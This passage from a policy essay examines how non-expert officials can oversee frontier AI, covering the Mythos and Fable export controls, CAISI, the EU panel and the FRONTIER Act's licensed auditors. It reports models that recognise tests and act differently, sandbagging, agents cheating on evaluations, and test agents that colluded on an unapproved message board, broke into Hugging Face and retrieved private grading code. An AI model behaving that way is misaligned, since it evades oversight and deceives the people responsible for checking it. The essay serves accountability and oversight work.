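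Officials had some specialist advice. Amazon's researchers had documented the jailbreak, and a White House official told *Politico* that the administration had consulted the NSA, which employs some of the world's best hackers, about their findings and felt it had "proof". Transformer reports that Fall had briefings on the model's abilities. It also reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, but that those tests had little influence on the decision.

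Transformer's view that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" therefore fits the decision to impose the controls, but CAISI had a larger role in ending them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covered the old safeguards, the researchers might have said so on 12 June had anyone asked. Anthropic was not a neutral source, and a published assessment by CAISI would have been better evidence.

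A lay official could usefully have asked that Friday whether models already on sale could do the same thing, though answering would have taken technical skill. Anthropic said at the time that they could, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. CAISI had access to other companies' models and could probably have checked within hours, but the government set a 90-minute deadline.

Officials can still argue that they were right to act first. The jailbreak might have been an early sign of worse ones, and Fable contained the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. An overseer who cannot judge a danger may do better to refuse than to approve. But the refusal harmed security as well as business. Organisations that had been using Mythos to repair their software lost access to it for two weeks, and the order, read strictly, barred Anthropic's foreign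 researchers from working on the fix.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to the earlier version of Mythos. The company later said it had added about 50 more. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the decision to fears about China.

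Anthropic's supporters suspected that the export controls were revenge for an earlier dispute. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the controls. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. The treatment of OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, gives his denial some support.

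### GPT-5.6 and the limits of borrowed powers

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before its launch. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step, and officials later approved a wider release. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a minor role in these decisions too. The government has not said publicly which test results led it to ask for the delay or to end it.

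This time the government seems not to have needed an order. Two weeks earlier it had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a request as optional. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive to Anthropic amounted to the compulsory approval system that the June order had disclaimed. Lawyers at Spencer Fane similarly thought the voluntary system had become coercive in practice.

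The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Export law lets the Commerce Department act without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the directive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal theory plausible but thought Congress should write proper standards if the government was going to switch models on and off. Amodei had called for something similar in an essay days before Lutnick's letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

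Congress has so far concentrated on CAISI's budget and legal status. H.R. 9363, a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not require developers to cooperate with the centre or officials to consult it before acting. A separate draft law by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the centre license private bodies to audit developers.

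A simple addition would be to require the commerce secretary to get a written assessment from the centre before restricting a model, or within a few days afterwards in an emergency. The secretary could overrule the centre, as the FDA can overrule its advisory committees, but he would have to explain why he disagreed with his own specialists, and Congress could ask to see their assessment.

### The European Union's scientific panel

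The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who must have no ties to any AI provider. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. It can also send one if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's highest-risk class but the Commission has not put it there.

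An alert allows the Commission to open an inquiry. It can demand documents and access to the model's code, and it can test the model or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

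If European experts had learned of the Fable jailbreak first, they could have sent the Commission an alert with their reasons. The Commission could have asked Anthropic for its test results and had independent specialists repeat Amazon's work. This would have taken far longer than 90 minutes, which might matter in an emergency. But the commissioners, who are mostly politicians, would have had a written technical case before they decided.

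The Commission does not have to act on an alert, so lay officials keep the final decision. The panel can only send an alert about a danger it has noticed, and its members do not routinely see developers' internal records. No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may have found nothing serious, raised its concerns informally, or learned too little to send an alert.

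The AI Office has fewer specialists in frontier models than the British institute, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing. But companies have a stronger reason to cooperate with the Office, because it can fine them. A body with Britain's testers and the EU's powers would be considerably better than either existing one.

### When the specialists can be misled

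The most serious objection to all three arrangements is that they assume specialists can find out what a model would do, which is sometimes not possible. Test questions may be too easy, or testers may not find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. Better research can fix these problems. A harder problem to fix is that some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

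Rost argues that even full access to a model's internal workings and training records would not solve this problem. Developers have described it in their own reports. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its models often recognised artificial test situations, and that it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition. CAISI also found that AI agents sometimes cheat on standard evaluations to get higher scores.

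Some arithmetic shows how misleading a clean result can be. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, and each test is an independent trial. If it never recognises a test, the chance that it passes 100 in a row is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%

Now suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It misbehaves in only 1% of tests overall, and the chance of 100 passes becomes

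0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A minister would hear that the model had passed every test, and both she and her specialists could easily take that as proof of safety.

The British institute has tested how well specialists can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to seem less capable than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes an exercise in which one team prepared several models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Giving the models a little extra training on correct answers revealed the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made them look suspicious. The exercise is a real example of a test that non-experts can use to judge inspectors, which is to plant faults and check whether the inspectors find them.

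The objection is much weaker when a test finds a danger. If a tester gets a model to explain how to attack a power station, the model can give that explanation, whether or not it detected the test. The jailbreaks that the British team found were real for the same reason. Officials can rely much more on a test that finds a danger than on a clean result, and they should be especially wary of a company that presents a clean result as a reason to relax.

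Rost notes that his comparison of six cases cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the rules, because the arrangements for overseeing the most capable systems, such as developers' voluntary commitments, also tend to have the weakest institutions behind them. Testers who could demand access and take as long as they needed would probably find more, even if models continued to recognise some tests.

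Overseers also have evidence that does not come from tests. The administration needed no knowledge of machine learning to object when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to its list of Mythos users, because it could compare the new list with the one it had approved. Officials can also ask, without technical knowledge, whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its safety staff objected to a launch. Employees who can report dangers without losing their jobs may alert officials to one that no outside tester thought to look for.

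Incidents can be even more convincing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites these disclosures as evidence that the capacity to check AI is falling behind its abilities. They do support that claim, since the tests themselves had got out of control. But the break-ins also left traces on other organisations' computers, and they matter to those organisations whether or not the model thought it was in a test.

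Incident reports come after some harm is done, and someone then has to understand them. That took OpenAI's own engineers about two months in 2026. Government specialists might catch such a problem sooner if they regularly read developers' incident logs and talked to the engineers who kept them. In March 2026, NIST described CAISI's agreements as covering access to models and the sharing of test results, but did not mention logs or interviews with staff.

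## Licensed private auditors and the FRONTIER Act

CAISI has few staff and can examine only what companies agree to show it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would give much of the work of checking frontier developers to private auditors licensed by the government, who would have a legal right to see the developers' records. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. They developed it from the draft law they had released in June.

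### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the bill comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the skill and speed to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, who compete to find good ways of achieving it. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators. Officials check the results and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing the target.

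This would suit non-expert overseers, who could judge outcomes without understanding methods. Suppose the government allows self-driving cars one death per 100 million miles, and the cars that one private regulator supervises drive 5 billion miles a year. Those cars should cause no more than about 50 deaths a year. If they cause 100, anybody can see that the regulator is failing.

Counting incidents works much less well for catastrophes. A strict auditor of frontier developers and a careless one might both go ten years without a disaster, so their records would look the same. Officials would then have to judge the auditors by their methods, which requires the expertise that Hadfield and Clark thought governments lacked.

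Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, has promoted a version of the idea in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The FRONTIER Act adopts the name.

### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers by size, and companies in each tier have its duties plus those of the tiers below it.

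| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
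| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO |

The top tier would probably contain about five companies.

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it handles catastrophic risks. It has to explain which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements.

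The compliance auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company promises to spend 100 hours testing whether each model could help someone make a virus. A careful accountant could confirm from the records that it did. A specialist would have to judge whether that was enough time, or whether the testers spent it on the right things.

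The IVO could see unredacted records and question the company's staff. At least every six months it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a bad report before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the IVO would then have another seven to say whether the answer was adequate. The public would get a redacted version of the report. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

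An unfavorable report would not stop a release. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO or denying it access, but not for rejecting its advice, although later regulations could require some corrections.

Only the Secretary could stop a model. He could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final one for 90 days, which he could renew if he found again that the danger was imminent. The company could demand a hearing, where he would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

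In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, these rules would still have let Howard Lutnick act within hours, but he would have had to believe that Anthropic's models threatened a catastrophe, and to say in the order what would end it. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls would remain available for other reasons, such as fear of Chinese access.

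The Secretary would need less technical advice than this suggests. He would have to consult the Under Secretary, whom he appoints, but could ignore the advice. Before issuing a final order, he would have to prepare a technical assessment only if he had already published methods for making one, so he could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

### Who would judge what

Congress would decide what counts as a catastrophe. The bill defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Legislators can set those numbers without technical training. The Under Secretary, with help from expert panels, would decide which IVOs were competent and independent enough to license. That is a much harder judgement, but officials could make it without also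 having to settle a dispute about a particular model.

The IVO would make the hardest judgement of all. It has to decide whether the company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion, and the worst accident would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident has an expected cost of

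0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

and the model passes. At a chance of 1 in 200 the cost is $50 billion, and it fails. Nobody has enough experience of such accidents to tell those two probabilities apart with much confidence.

Even if the IVO knew the probability, it would be deciding how much risk other people should bear in exchange for the benefits. Many people would reject a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, however beneficial the model was. Mittelsteadt's argument about technical deference applies here, because the bill lets a private firm of specialists answer a question that belongs to elected officials. Congress could instead set the highest probability of a catastrophe it would accept and ask the IVO only to estimate whether a model exceeds it. The estimates would be rough, but legislators would have to defend the limit.

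### The developer picks and pays its judge

Boeing selected the engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. An IVO would be more independent than those engineers because it would be a separate, licensed organisation, but the developer would still choose it and pay its fees.

The bill has some protections against this. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were in fact independent. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. IVOs would therefore have a good reason to document the weaknesses they find.

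Other parts of the bill are weaker. It bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations. It also doesn't stop a developer from hiring a friendlier IVO the following year. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is there because few firms would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves a dishonest IVO with little to lose except its licence.

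Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and thinks that a damning report would bring a 50% chance of losing the contract. Honesty then costs it $10 million on average. If its licence is worth $60 million and there is a 10% chance that someone will expose a false report, lying costs

0.1 × $60 million = $6 million

and is the cheaper choice. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% makes lying cost $12 million, which is enough to keep the IVO honest. So would preventing the developer from replacing it.

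Supporters of the bill can reply that companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors rely on those audits. But Congress had to strengthen that system after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from it as a consultant than as an auditor. Congress created a board to inspect auditors, restricted their consulting work, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them. The board said that in 2023 its inspectors found serious shortcomings in about 46% of the audits they examined, though the inspectors had chosen many of those audits because they looked risky. There is also far less agreement about how to audit AI than about how to audit accounts.

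### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on the problem comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested another arrangement at 473 plants.

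About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The rest had several changes made at once. The regulator assigned their auditors at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so plants could not reward or punish them. Independent technicians repeated some of the readings, and the auditors knew this would happen. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

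Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. The technicians' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they were made up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were also more honest under the new one, so their false reports under the old one were evidently not due to a lack of skill.

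The plants also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers made them together. Audits of frontier AI are also harder to check than measurements of smoke. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the particles in a chimney again and get nearly the same answer, whereas two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a company's safeguards were adequate. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. If three IVOs served five developers, each developer would have a one in three chance of getting any particular IVO, and would know all three well.

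Even so, someone else could check much of what an IVO reports. A second team could repeat a test on the same model, or check whether a safeguard was on when the report said it was. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is close to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but the bill does not require a different IVO to do the assessment. The bill would deter false reports more if officials chose at random which reports to check and always gave them to another team.

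Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The most useful change to the July version would be to have the government assign IVOs to developers. The Gujarat results suggest that assignment should come with central payment and repeat checks. If developers still paid IVOs directly, they could dispute bills or offer the IVOs other work. If nobody repeated the tests, even a government-assigned IVO could save itself work by copying what the developer told it.

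### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The public first heard about the intrusion from Hugging Face, and OpenAI published its own account five days later.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A legislator can understand most of this without technical training, and can ask why a company believed its agents were isolated when they were not. But as a private organisation,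 METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, and it started work only after the attack.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week that news of the incident broke. A lawmaker said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that the incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In August, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the sponsors, asked for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

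The bill's best-known provision, which requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, might not have revealed the problem much sooner. The June draft allowed 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if it harms nobody, but the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant, so the 72 hours would probably have started only after the company's audit in July. The report would then have gone to the Under Secretary in confidence, and Congress would have had to wait for an annual summary without company names, starting in 2028.

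An IVO would have had a better chance of finding the problem in May or June, because it could have read OpenAI's logs and questioned the engineers who noticed the traffic. It might have misread the traffic too. It would have needed skilled people who read logs regularly, but the bill would allow an IVO to spend most of its time on policy documents. Good records would also have helped. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and the people who verify the records are truly independent. A note written in May about the strange traffic would be better evidence than an engineer's memory of it in August.

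Subramanyam's containment rules could help if they replaced the engineers' judgement with a simple trigger. For example, a developer might have to report whenever a model under test reached a network it was not supposed to reach. That rule would have applied in May, whether or not anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. But most such events may be harmless. If five developers each had 40 a month, the Under Secretary would receive 2,400 reports a year and would need skilled staff, for whom the bill provides no money, to find the few that mattered.

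### Systems that outsiders do not know about

Hugging Face could raise the alarm because the agents had broken into its systems. Other incidents have no outside victim to report them. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, nobody outside the company would have had a reason to ask about it.

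Leading developers use models internally that are stronger than any they sell. These are harder to oversee than products on sale, because officials cannot ask about a model without knowing that it exists. The bill deals with this problem better than most earlier proposals. IVOs would have to consider the risks of internal use, and the Secretary could stop that use in an emergency. Large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks every three months.

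But the company would write that summary itself, and the bill does not require it to list its internal models. Developers also have to register with the government, but they give their owners and addresses on the form, not their models. A smaller company could reveal even less. Suppose it has spent $3 billion on AI, earns $10 million, and uses its models only for its own research. Its revenue is too low for the large tier, and it has to publish a report on a model only when it offers the model to others. The government might hear nothing about the company's work until the company had a serious incident.

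Congress could close much of this gap by requiring every developer to tell the Under Secretary when it begins to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Whether a company has passed the threshold is a matter of fact, so officials would know to ask about the model without first judging whether it was dangerous.

Employees are the other source of information. OpenAI's outside directors learned of the unapproved test in India from a remark in a hallway, and several Boeing delegates knew of dangers in MCAS that the FAA never learned about. The June draft prohibited developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, but the July bill left that section out. The sponsors may have dropped it because they kept only the parts of the draft that concerned commerce. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical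 Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

That complaint is slightly too strong, because employees, like any member of the public, could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel. But nothing in the bill would prevent a company from dismissing an employee who did. The Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer, but not reports from the public. After OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, whatever its reasons, employees elsewhere might reasonably want more protection than the bill offers.

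Some of the whistleblowers the law protects will be wrong, and a few may use it to avoid a deserved dismissal. But an official who receives a mistaken warning can ask the IVO to look into it and lose a few days, which is better than never hearing a correct warning because an employee was afraid to give it.

### Government auditors or private ones

If the developer's choice of auditor is the problem, the government could do the auditing itself. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable testers, and it has no clients to lose. The cost would be small for the largest developers. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year. If the five largest developers split that equally, each would pay about $17 million, or roughly 0.5% of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI to reach the top tier.

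Private auditors could also pay far more than the federal salary cap and hire within weeks. Several competing IVOs might notice dangers that a single agency would miss. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days. A president could not remove an IVO's director that way, but the administration could still put pressure on IVOs through their licences. A mixed system seems best, in which private specialists do most of the inspecting and the government assigns them, pays them from a levy on developers, and keeps enough engineers of its own to repeat some of the work.

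The idea of outside assessment has support well beyond the bill's sponsors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of policymakers, companies and advocates who want it, and reviews proposals from states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. Scott Franklin of Florida, one of the sponsors, stressed in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill would affect only a handful of companies, not start-ups.

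### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk rules on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce laws that apply to every kind of business.

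The bill's preemption of state law is narrower than the June draft's, which would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. Progressives in Trahan's own state objected to the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). LawAI said Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with less preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill because its preemption was narrower, according to Capitol Releases. ARI still objected to the preemption.

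California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a safety framework and report incidents. It also bars retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outside audit. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* says mandatory third-party audits are rapidly becoming the standard for state laws, and gives Illinois as its example. The federal bill would add licensed IVOs, which would do more than check whether a company kept its promises.

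Critics have a stronger argument about the timing. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duties would come later. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, developers would not need a federal safety framework until 2028. The Under Secretary would have until the end of June 2027 to write the rules for IVOs. If the first IVO got its licence that October, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until April 2029. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

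States can also sue AI companies. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The bill would still allow such a suit under laws that apply to all businesses. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but it normally takes years and begins after the harm.

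The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending before two House committees in early September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 1 December, Trahan argued that voters had backed rules for AI in the midterm elections and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them, according to Targeted News Service. Her bill, like Takano's to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
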